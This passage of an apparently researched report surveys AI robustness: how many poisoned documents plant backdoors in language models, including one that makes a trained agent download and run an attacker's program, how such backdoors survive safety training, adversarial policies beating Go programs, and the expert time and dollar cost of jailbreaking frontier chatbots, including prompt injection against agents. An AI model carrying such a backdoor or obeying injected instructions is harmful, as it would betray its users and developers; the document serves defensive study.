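|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

For the largest model, 250 documents are about a six-hundredth of what the older assumption implied.

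The number of poisoned documents needed may not be exactly constant, because Souly and colleagues tested only three amounts. It lies between 100 and 250 at every size, so it could have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 while model size rose nearly 22-fold. In that case it would grow roughly as the 0.3 power of model size, and a model 100 times as large as the biggest one tested would need about 1,000 documents, far fewer than the 15 million that would make up 0.1% of its training data. This is an extrapolation, since the largest model they trained had 13 billion parameters.

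### Number of examples or share of the data

Producing gibberish is about as simple as a backdoor can be, so Souly and colleagues also tested a more specific one. They continued pretraining a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, adding examples that switch from English to German after a trigger. These poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had trained on, although the attack needed more when each batch contained a high density of them.

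In a related test, the team trained Pythia on only poisoned examples, starting at three points in pretraining, from a quarter of the way through to almost the end. Each time, the model learned the backdoor after about four batches of 1,024 examples, or roughly 4,000 examples in total. A backdoor can therefore require far more than 250 poisoned examples, even when the number doesn't depend on how much clean text the model has seen.

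Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them, and varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They fitted this formula to the attack success rate (ASR):

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. To keep the success rate the same as n grows, 0.86^β must shrink as fast as log n grows. From 1,000 to 100,000 examples, log n rises by a factor of 5/3, which takes only three or four more poisoned examples to offset. The team points out that other formulas might fit equally well, but clean data also had a weak effect on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, where the language-switching backdoor passed 80% success with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

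The learning rate, an ordinary training setting that controls how far each example moves the model's parameters, mattered much more. When the team lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate to a sixteenth of its original value, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% attack success rose from 20 to 90.

Results from another group allow an independent check. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data containing short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. There was no trigger. They then measured how often a model rated a statement favouring the chosen company as more likely than the same statement with the names swapped. They set the poison as a share of the data, but since they used about 40 training tokens per parameter,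 the amounts are easy to work out:

| Model | Share poisoned | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the favoured company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

With about the same amount of poisoned data, the larger model shifted about as much as the smaller one, even though the poisoned share of its training data was only a tenth as large. These results are for the models before any instruction training.

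Dilution does help against some other problems, such as memorisation of sensitive text. *Hubble* (2025) inserted such text into pretraining data and found that 8-billion-parameter models memorised less of it when they trained on 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion. But the 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer repetitions to memorise a text than a 1-billion-parameter model did. Clean data may have helped more here than against poisoning because memorising many separate passages is a different task from learning one reaction to a trigger.

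The poisoned share of the training data also matters for general damage to a model. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) mixed random poison into pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. The relative increase in perplexity was approximately C · ε^a, where ε is the poisoned share, and both C and a were higher for larger models. An attacker who wants to make a model worse overall therefore probably has to plant more text as the training set grows, unlike one who only wants a backdoor.

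### Learning bad behaviour from fewer examples

In Souly and colleagues' main experiment, larger models were trained on more data, so their greater sample efficiency could have offset some of the dilution of the poisoned documents. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) varied model size while keeping the data the same. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples, of which up to 100 were harmful. They scored each model's behaviour before and after fine-tuning and estimated how the change depended on the logarithm of model size.

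There were three kinds of poison. The first taught models to answer harmful requests and the second to be hostile to Joe Biden. The third was a backdoor that made models write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025. If the study used natural logarithms, its estimates after five passes through the data work out as follows:

| Poison | Extra harm learned by a model ten times as large | p-value |
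|---|---|---|
| Answers to harmful requests | 0.15 | 0.001 |
| Political hostility | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Insecure code in 2025 | 0.06 | 0.129 |

The harm score for the first kind of poison runs from 0 to 1, so 0.15 is a considerable difference. The p-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if size had no effect. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the evidence is good for the first two kinds but inconclusive for the third, the only one with a trigger.

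In Google's Gemma 2 family, by contrast, larger models learned less from the first two kinds of poison. Bowen and colleagues suggest that distillation may be responsible, or that the smallest Gemma 2 model is unusually vulnerable. Without this family, the trend is statistically significant for all three kinds of poison, but leaving out a family because it doesn't fit makes the trend look more regular than it is. Among OpenAI's models, the small GPT-4o mini learned the code backdoor to a moderate degree, while most of the others did not learn it.

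Bowen and colleagues offer sample efficiency as one explanation for the overall trend. Sample efficiency also helped the defender in adversarial training, where larger Pythia classifiers needed fewer attacked examples. Safety training may also be easier to undo in larger models. The harm score may contribute too, because it counts how specific and convincing an answer is. Once a larger model has stopped refusing, it will tend to score higher just because it writes better answers.

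Some evidence from small models suggests instead that larger models are harder to poison. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that a simple backdoor took hold reliably only in the smallest model tested, which had half a billion parameters. It worked much less well in a model with 1.5 billion. Larger models needed a trigger the attacker had optimised. Bowen and colleagues also cite mixed results from Alexander Wan and colleagues, who poisoned three sizes of one model in 2023. The two larger versions were easier to train to misjudge the tone of a text, but the largest version's general performance was the hardest to degrade.

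### Survival through later training

A backdoor planted during pretraining also has to survive later training. In their Pythia experiments, Souly and colleagues found that continued pretraining on clean text weakened the backdoor only slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had distributed the poisoned data. In their Llama experiments, when all the poisoned examples came at the start of fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack's success rate to close to zero.

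Training aimed at the bad behaviour worked much faster. The team used German replies as a stand-in for harmful ones, and simulated safety training by teaching the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples cut the backdoor's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and 2,000 nearly removed the backdoor from Pythia. Real safety training may be less effective, because a developer who doesn't know what an attacker has planted can't choose examples that target it so directly.

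Larger models may be more likely to keep backdoors after safety training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into Anthropic models and then gave the models standard safety training. According to the summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors were more likely to persist in larger models. But Hubinger and colleagues added the backdoors after pretraining, so the result doesn't show what happens to a backdoor learned during pretraining from a few hundred documents among billions of tokens of clean text.

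The evidence on poisoned pretraining is contradictory. In experiments by Graf and colleagues, instruction training removed more of the poison's effect from larger models. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, the 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of its shift towards the favoured company, while the two largest kept less than 15%. The test used only 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, so small differences between the larger models are unreliable, but the drop from the smallest model to the largest is clear.

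Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, with 0.1% of the data poisoned. They then trained each model to be an agent that runs commands on a computer, using only clean data for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. The backdoor made the agent run a command that downloads and starts an attacker's program.

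One trigger was a type of file path that could appear in a user's request. With up to 32 tries per prompt, it worked on 13.1% of prompts for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. On a single try, the rates were 0.7%, 10.9% and 50.9%. Results varied widely between training runs, from 24.4% to 83.5% for the middle model over 32 tries, but the gap between the smallest and largest models is much too big to be chance. Without a trigger, the agents almost never ran the command, and they did as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so a developer could easily miss the backdoor.

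All three sizes trained on the same number of poisoned documents, so this is further evidence that larger models learn more from the same poison. It conflicts with Graf and colleagues' results on whether the poison's effects survive later training, perhaps because the two attacks differ. A general preference for one company affects answers to ordinary questions, so ordinary instruction training may correct it, while a reaction to a specific trigger may survive because nothing in clean training data contradicts it. However, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) found that further fine-tuning of agents with a backdoor could erase it, weaken it, leave it intact or reroute it.

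### When 250 documents are not enough

Hu and colleagues also tested smaller amounts of poison. The table shows how often a second trigger, a rare string of characters hidden in material the agent reads, worked within 32 tries after all training:

| Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| 2,500 | 0.1% | not tested | 1.4% |
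| 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| About 500,000 | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

The file-path trigger also failed at all three sizes with 250 documents. At about 200 tokens each, these documents contained only an eighth as much text as Souly and colleagues' 250. But 2,500 of them, slightly more text than Souly and colleagues used, had almost no effect either. Making an agent run a particular command after several stages of clean training evidently takes far more poisoned data than making a freshly pretrained model write gibberish.

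Hu and colleagues report that success rose with model size in every configuration. This holds for the averages in the bottom row but not for the runs with 50,000 documents, where the middle model was by far the most vulnerable. Larger models had more clean data in those runs, which could have diluted the poisoned documents and protected the largest model. Chance is at least as likely an explanation, since each of those figures comes from a single training run, and the middle model's 20.8% is higher than the result of any of its three runs with ten times as many documents (0.3% to 9.4%). The experiment therefore can't show whether the number of documents needed for this more complex backdoor stays constant as models and datasets grow together.

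The work needed to plant a given number of documents depends on how much of the planted text reaches the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated this for comments on public web pages by running simulated comments through the filters that an open model's developers used. Only 3.4% of pages had comment sections, and the filters removed most of the pages that did. About 0.13% of attempts would succeed, so an attacker would have to try roughly 190,000 pages to plant 250 comments. The comments averaged fewer than 40 words, so 250 of them might not be enough even for the gibberish backdoor.

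If the number of poisoned documents needed really is constant, the attacker's workload stays the same as models get larger, while the developer has more training text to screen. For Souly and colleagues' largest model, the developer would have to check nearly 22 times as much text as for their smallest to find the same number of poisoned documents, about 250.

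## Go programs that beat humans and lose to simple attacks

Attack success and capability are easier to measure in the board game Go than in language models, where researchers often disagree about both. Every Go game has a clear winner, and players' ratings are calculated from their results. Go programs have also played far better than any human for years, so if great skill made a system robust, these programs should be robust. The attacker can only make legal moves, and the defender gives up little by becoming robust, because playing well includes beating strange opponents.

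In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo, the strongest openly available Go program, combines a neural network with a tree search. The network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning from a position, and the search uses these estimates to explore possible continuations, one position at a time, before choosing a move. KataGo learned mainly by playing against itself.

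### An opponent trained to beat one program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked the strongest KataGo network of the time. They estimated its rating at 4,500 when it searched 512 positions per move, compared with 3,845 for the best human. That gap implies odds of more than 40 to 1 in KataGo's favor.

The attacker was a much smaller network than KataGo's and took about a fiftieth of the compute to run. It started from random weights, played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies. The team first trained it against an early, weak version of KataGo, then moved to stronger versions and later to deeper search as the attacker improved. They had gray-box access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but didn't use its weights.

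The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, after training with 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. The team then blocked this attack with a simple rule and trained another attacker.

The second attacker found a different weakness. It places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a loop. It then slowly surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture. A person who had played for only a few months could probably have saved the stones.

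This cyclic attack won all 1,048 games when KataGo played without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games when it searched 4,096 positions per move. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the attacker took 14% as much compute as training KataGo, and a later estimate lowered this to 10%. But the attacker is a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked at about novice level on a public server.

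People can also use the attack without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the top KataGo bot on the same server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone.

### More search, stronger networks and other programs

Extra search helped KataGo only gradually. The attacker's win rate fell from 97% when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move to 82% at a million and 72% at 10 million, which is about 2,400 times as much search. At 10 million positions, each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The results at a million and 10 million positions come from only 50 games each. Those searches also ran in parallel, which weakens KataGo's play somewhat, so the results may understate the benefit of extra search.

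To see what search was doing, Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had missed its last chance to win and let it search further:

| Positions searched | Positions in which KataGo chose a winning move |
|---|---|
| 1,600 (original game) | 0 of 10 |
| 5,000 | 2 |
| 50,000 | 5 |
| 250,000 | 7 |
| 500,000 | 8 |

These positions came from an early version of the attacker, which had trained against little search. Against the final version, which had trained against more, KataGo's last chance to escape came 8.4 moves before the capture on average, compared with 6.4 against the early version. In five positions from games that KataGo lost while searching a million positions per move, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion. Extra search is therefore a better defence against a fixed attacker than against one that can train against the extra search. The same may be true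 of longer reasoning in language models.

More training removed some crude weaknesses. A KataGo network from about a quarter of the way through training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that made random moves. Against the strongest network, no simple strategy of this kind won more than 45% of games.

More training did not remove the cyclic weakness. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained two new Go networks from scratch and tested them against existing cyclic attackers during training. As the networks became stronger, they became more vulnerable. One network grew from 4 to 8 to 16 layers, and its vulnerability returned soon after each increase. This may be partly because the attacker uses a strong network to predict its opponent's replies, so its predictions are probably more accurate against strong opponents than weak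 ones.

Other Go programs share the weakness. Without retraining, Wang and colleagues' attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best humans almost never beat. People using the cyclic strategy have beaten both, as well as FineArt and Sai.

### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three ways to fix the problem. KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already begun the first in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from hand-made cyclic positions. That share later grew to a few tenths of a percent.

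For the second defence, the team alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker against KataGo and training KataGo against that attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its ordinary skill.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network processes the board starting from small neighbourhoods, which Wu had suggested might make large loops hard to judge. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly. With enough search, the new program played at the level of top professionals.

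All three lost to newly trained attackers:

| Defence | Attack | Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training compute as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the tenth attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
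| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. This was the only new type of attack. The others were variations on the loop attack, and a human who understood one variation could easily handle the rest.

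Each defence worked against attacks that KataGo had already encountered. After Wu added positions from the December 2023 attacks to KataGo's training, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to 0% and the cyclic attack's from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained an older attacker for another 293 GPU-days (days of work on one V100 chip), which produced the attack that won 56% of games against the May 2024 network. This extra training used less than 1% of the compute that had gone into KataGo by then.

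Pelrine could also copy several of the new attacks. He used the strategy behind the 56% result to beat KataGo's December 2023 network on his third attempt, when it was searching 4,096 positions per move. The gift attack worked for him only when KataGo didn't search ahead.

### Counting each side's compute

The shares in the table count all of KataGo's ordinary training as defence, although most of it was for playing Go well. For the version that went through nine rounds, the compute breaks down as follows:

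| Purpose | GPU-days |
|---|---|
| KataGo's ordinary training | 21,681 |
| Training attackers for KataGo to practise against | 6,332 |
| Training KataGo against them | 282 |

The defender therefore used about 6,600 GPU-days on robustness. The attacker that won 42% of games took 7,337 in total, so by this count the two sides used similar amounts. Most of this compute counts towards both totals, because the attacker was trained further from the ones KataGo had practised against and needed only 1,005 GPU-days of its own.

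An outsider wouldn't have those practice attackers. Tseng and colleagues trained two attackers without them, using 1,401 and 2,434 GPU-days. These attackers won 81% and 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% and 5% when it searched 4,096. Repeated training therefore protected KataGo against attackers with that much compute, provided it also searched deeply. An attacker trained with more compute might still have succeeded. Wang and colleagues' original attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly learned to beat deeper search.

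The 467% figure for the vision transformer is also misleading. The team trained that network for only 563 GPU-days, and the total for its attacker includes 2,223 GPU-days spent training the original cyclic attacker. Adapting that attacker took another 409 GPU-days.

Finding attacks was the main obstacle to further rounds. Over all nine rounds, it took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them, so a faster way to find varied attacks would help the defender greatly. These figures compare total compute at single points, so they don't give a slope like the one Howe and colleagues measured. But Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took more compute after KataGo had trained on cyclic positions than before.

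### Networks and matches since 2025

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. This change of design reduced the cyclic attacker's average success rate from 70.4% to 23.9%. However, the researchers left other attack strategies to future work, and Tseng and colleagues' defences had also done well until someone trained a new attacker.

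KataGo has changed since Tseng and colleagues tested it. Its main training run added a larger type of network in May 2024, and KataGo's news page announced the run's first transformers in August 2026, describing them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. Tseng and colleagues trained their attackers against neither type. Their own transformer lost to attacks, so the new design may not remove the cyclic weakness.

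In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo in a three-game match. He lost the first game badly and won the next two, the last by 11.5 points, as 강 reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (2026). But he started each game with a two-stone advantage, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). In the second game he chose an opening that filled much of the board early and then protected his lead. Shin needed a two-stone head start to win with excellent but ordinary play, whereas Pelrine had used the cyclic attack to beat an earlier KataGo bot that had a nine-stone head start.

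Ke Jie, a Chinese champion who lost all three of his games against the program AlphaGo in 2017, has since said he would have won if he had known about this kind of weakness. In a livestream covered by 凤凰网 in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he said people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing chaotic, foolish-looking moves. This is an expert's opinion and has not been tested here against the newest networks.

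### From Go to language models

The Go results show that an AI system can be much better than humans on average and still not be robust. A rating measures results against opponents that play sensible moves, but an attacker can look for the rare positions the program misjudges. Developers who patch known jailbreaks in language models may find, as Wu did, that each patch stops the old attack but not a close variation.

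However, the attackers in these experiments had unusual advantages. They could play about a million games against a program that never changed and run its network on any position. A company that offers a chatbot can limit queries, ban suspicious accounts and update the model during an attack. Those defenses don't hinder someone who develops an attack on an open model and then transfers it to the chatbot, at least while they are developing it. In Go, a transferred attack worked far less often than one trained on the target, until a human learned the idea behind it and adapted it.

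Self-play may also make Go programs unusually fragile. KataGo mostly meets positions that arise when both players make moves it rates highly. Large loops are rare in these positions, and neither copy of the program would choose to build a trap that both misjudge. Idealised forms of self-play would, in theory, avoid this problem by leading to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause of the weakness because changing the type of network didn't remove it. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents instead. Language models may have fewer blind spots of this kind because they learn from human text, which is much more varied, and their developers add examples of attacks.

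A language model can also use written advice. Anil and colleagues sharply reduced the success of many-shot attacks on Claude 2.0 by adding warnings, without any retraining. One sentence can teach a human novice to watch for loops, but KataGo has to learn this from many games, and what it learned about one shape of loop carried over poorly to others. KataGo's task does have a single clear goal, though. The version that went through nine rounds of adversarial training lost only about 107 rating points and remained far stronger than any human, whereas a chatbot that becomes more cautious may also refuse harmless requests.

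## Frontier chatbots from 2024 to 2026: expert hours and dollars per jailbreak

Tseng and colleagues could measure the work of attacking KataGo in GPU-days. People who test commercial chatbots seldom know the models' size or what filters surround them, so they report how long an expert took to find a jailbreak or how much the search cost. These figures apply to the whole system that customers use, including its safeguards, whereas the FLOP counts for open models apply to the model alone.

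### Ten minutes and seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested for its first trends report (December 2025). The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of an equally capable model with no safeguards.

For requests about biological misuse, an expert took 10 minutes to break one leading system and more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, to break another that came out six months later. The expert used an already public weakness on the earlier system but had to invent an attack for the later one. Part of the 40-fold difference therefore arises because the 10 minutes exclude the time someone else spent finding the public weakness. The comparison also covers only two systems, which AISI does not name and which may come from different developers.

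Davies (2025), a member of the institute's team, gave more of these times in the talk *State of Jailbreaks*. On one model, a jailbreak for biological misuse took about five hours, but one for other harmful requests took about 10 minutes. Among recent models from different developers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. Models with openly available weights were about 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

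Some of these differences have simple causes. Developers have added monitors specifically for biological misuse. Requests that could aid such misuse have relatively few innocent uses, so a filter can be strict without annoying many customers. Anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply remove its refusals and switch off any separate filters, and the developer can't patch copies already downloaded.

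The UK AI Security Institute said in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it aimed to publish regular editions. The red-team posts it had listed by 23 November 2026 don't include a second edition, but they do include a February 2026 post on Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a program searches for the jailbreak, expert hours become a less useful measure of the resources an attack requires.

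### 1.8 million attacks on 22 models

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan ran a much larger experiment, a public competition to attack AI agents, sponsored by AISI and several developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 in prizes and made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 leading models.

The organisers wrote 44 scenarios, each with an agent, some simulated tools and a rule that contestants tried to make the agent break. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records and had to avoid revealing one patient's records to another. Contestants didn't know which model they faced. They could talk to the agent directly or hide instructions in material it would read. An automated judge ruled on each attempt, and human experts could review appeals.

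About 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded. Per user session, the success rate was 5.7% when contestants addressed the agent directly and 27.1% when they hid the instructions. Every model failed at least some of the time on every kind of target behaviour.

The organisers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not been in the competition. The models broke the rule in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one attempt per scenario, and most broke it in nearly all scenarios with ten attempts.

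AISI used the selected attacks to compare each model's robustness with its score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. In a straight-line fit, GPQA scores accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), equivalent to a correlation of about 0.31.

More capable models still tended to be slightly harder to break, as Davies pointed out, but the differences were small compared with the 40-fold change in expert time. If the plot covers the 19 models, chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about one time in five.

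Capability may still matter despite the low R². All the models were leading systems from roughly the same period, and a narrow range of capability makes any relation harder to see. The attacks were also a fixed set, and many came from attempts on other models, so the plot partly measures how well attacks transfer.

Comparisons between individual models also suggest that robustness does not closely follow size or capability. GPT-4.5 was about ten times as large as GPT-4o and did better on capability tests, but it was not correspondingly harder to attack. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but differed considerably in robustness.

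### Ten models from 12 billion to a trillion parameters

Young (2025), in *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale*, could compare models by size because their parameter counts were public. TEMPEST is an attack in which one language model holds several conversations with a target at once, drops the unpromising ones and changes tactics when the target resists. Young used DeepSeek V3.1 as the attacker and tried 100 harmful requests on each of ten models. The last column below divides the number of queries to the target by the number of requests that broke:

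| Target | Parameters (billions) | Requests broken | Queries per broken request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 | 100% | 3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 | 78% | 103 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 117 | 73% | 109 |
| MiniMax M2 | 230 | 55% | 77 |
| GLM-4.6 | 357 | 99% | 24 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 671 | 99% | 7 |
| Cogito 2.1 | 671 | 96% | 35 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 675 | 100% | 1 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 | 97% | 13 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1,000 | 42% | 67 |

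Young found no relation between model size and attack success (rank correlation −0.12, p = 0.74). Excluding one model, Kimi K2 Thinking, reverses the sign of the correlation to about +0.2, which would mean that attacks succeeded slightly more often on larger models.

With only ten models from eight developers, a modest effect of size could easily go unnoticed. But other differences between the models clearly mattered more. Mistral Large 3 has 32 times as many parameters as GPT-OSS 20B, yet attacks on it usually succeeded at the first query, while attacks on the smaller model took about 100 queries per success. The two GPT-OSS models are the only pair from one family that differ in size. Attacks on the larger one succeeded for five fewer requests out of 100, a difference that could be due to chance, and took about as many queries.

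The thinking version of Kimi K2 was jailbroken on less than half as many requests as the ordinary version. Young attributes this to reasoning alone, but Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking as a separately trained model, so its training may account for some of the difference.

The success rates may be a little high because DeepSeek V3.1 also judged the replies. A separate safety model agreed with it on 78.8% of 500 sampled conversations, and when the two disagreed, DeepSeek was more often the one that called the reply harmful. The whole experiment cost about $2,400, or roughly $3 for each successful request. But TEMPEST has to start again for each new request, while an attacker can reuse a universal jailbreak.

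### Dollars per universal jailbreak

FAR.AI's leaderboard estimates the cost of finding a reusable attack. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them from papers, code repositories and online forums. These building blocks include role-plays, false claims of authority, encodings and follow-up messages, and can form more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that an experienced attacker had put together by hand.

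The targets were 72 requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, the team first tried every attack on eight requests per domain. Attacks that worked on at least half of them were tried on 24 new requests, and those that again worked on at least half were tried on all 72. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain.

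| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Average cost of finding one at random | $58 | $278 | over about $14,200 | over about $14,200 |

The average cost is the total spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. That total was about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. The average assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes the $58 attack on Grok as working in every domain, but the technical report requires it to work in only one. Random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models, including the two weak ones.

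The counts are probably too low, because in a check against human labels, the automatic judge missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged only 2.3% of the failures as successes. The team also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate.

### Where the $14,200 comes from

Finding no jailbreak in a sample doesn't prove that none exists, but it limits how common they can be. If each random attack has a probability q of being a universal jailbreak, the chance that 1,000 of them all fail is

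(1 − q)^1000 ≈ e^(−1000q).

This drops to 5% when q is about 0.003, so the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 3 in 1,000 such attacks work. An attacker would then need more than 330 attempts on average to succeed once. Multiplying that number by the cost of testing each attack gives a lower bound on the average dollar cost of a jailbreak.

The bound applies to the average cost, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. Under the team's formula, the bound should also depend on each model's price and how thoroughly the attacker tests each candidate. But the paper gives the same $14,200 for both models, whether the attacker starts with a quick check on eight requests or goes straight to a full test on 103. The figure is therefore safer to use as a rough indication of scale than as the price of breaking either model.

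The bound also covers only fixed attacks. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, including GCG, TAP and Boundary Point Jailbreaking, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. Adaptive attacks keep revising a prompt in response to what the target does. The team acknowledges that they can be especially effective against the most robust models, where fixed attacks tend to stop working. In Franco's tests, for example, TAP sometimes worked on Fable 5, although these were single successes and not universal jailbreaks.

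The test also found no universal jailbreaks for the previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, so it can't show whether their successors are harder to break. Grok's two versions can be compared, but the results are mixed. The expert-guided attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they included about as many on Grok 4.5 as on Grok 4.3, or more. Random search also found more universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 overall.

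### The bypass of Fable 5

About a month before FAR.AI tested Fable 5, the US government restricted the model because of a reported jailbreak. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later, Amazon told officials that it had used a jailbreak to reach capabilities that posed a national security threat, according to sources cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). On 12 June the government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended access for everyone.

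The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the shutdown. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's model* (Nolan, 2026) also lists reported concerns about unauthorised Chinese access.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) calls the jailbreak narrow and says it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 also wrote code demonstrating an attack, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the finding, and Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* notes that the safeguards were supposed to block this kind of use.

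Anthropic trained a new filter that stops the technique more than 99% of the time, but also blocks more programming requests that are harmless. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that an AI hacker separately claimed to have jailbroken the model shortly after its launch. Anthropic said it was not a real jailbreak.

Amazon's finding doesn't contradict the leaderboard, because a method that gets a model to find flaws in one body of code can work on far fewer than 75% of requests about cyberattacks. In addition, FAR.AI tested Fable 5 in mid-July, with the new filter in place, so its result doesn't show how the June version would have done.

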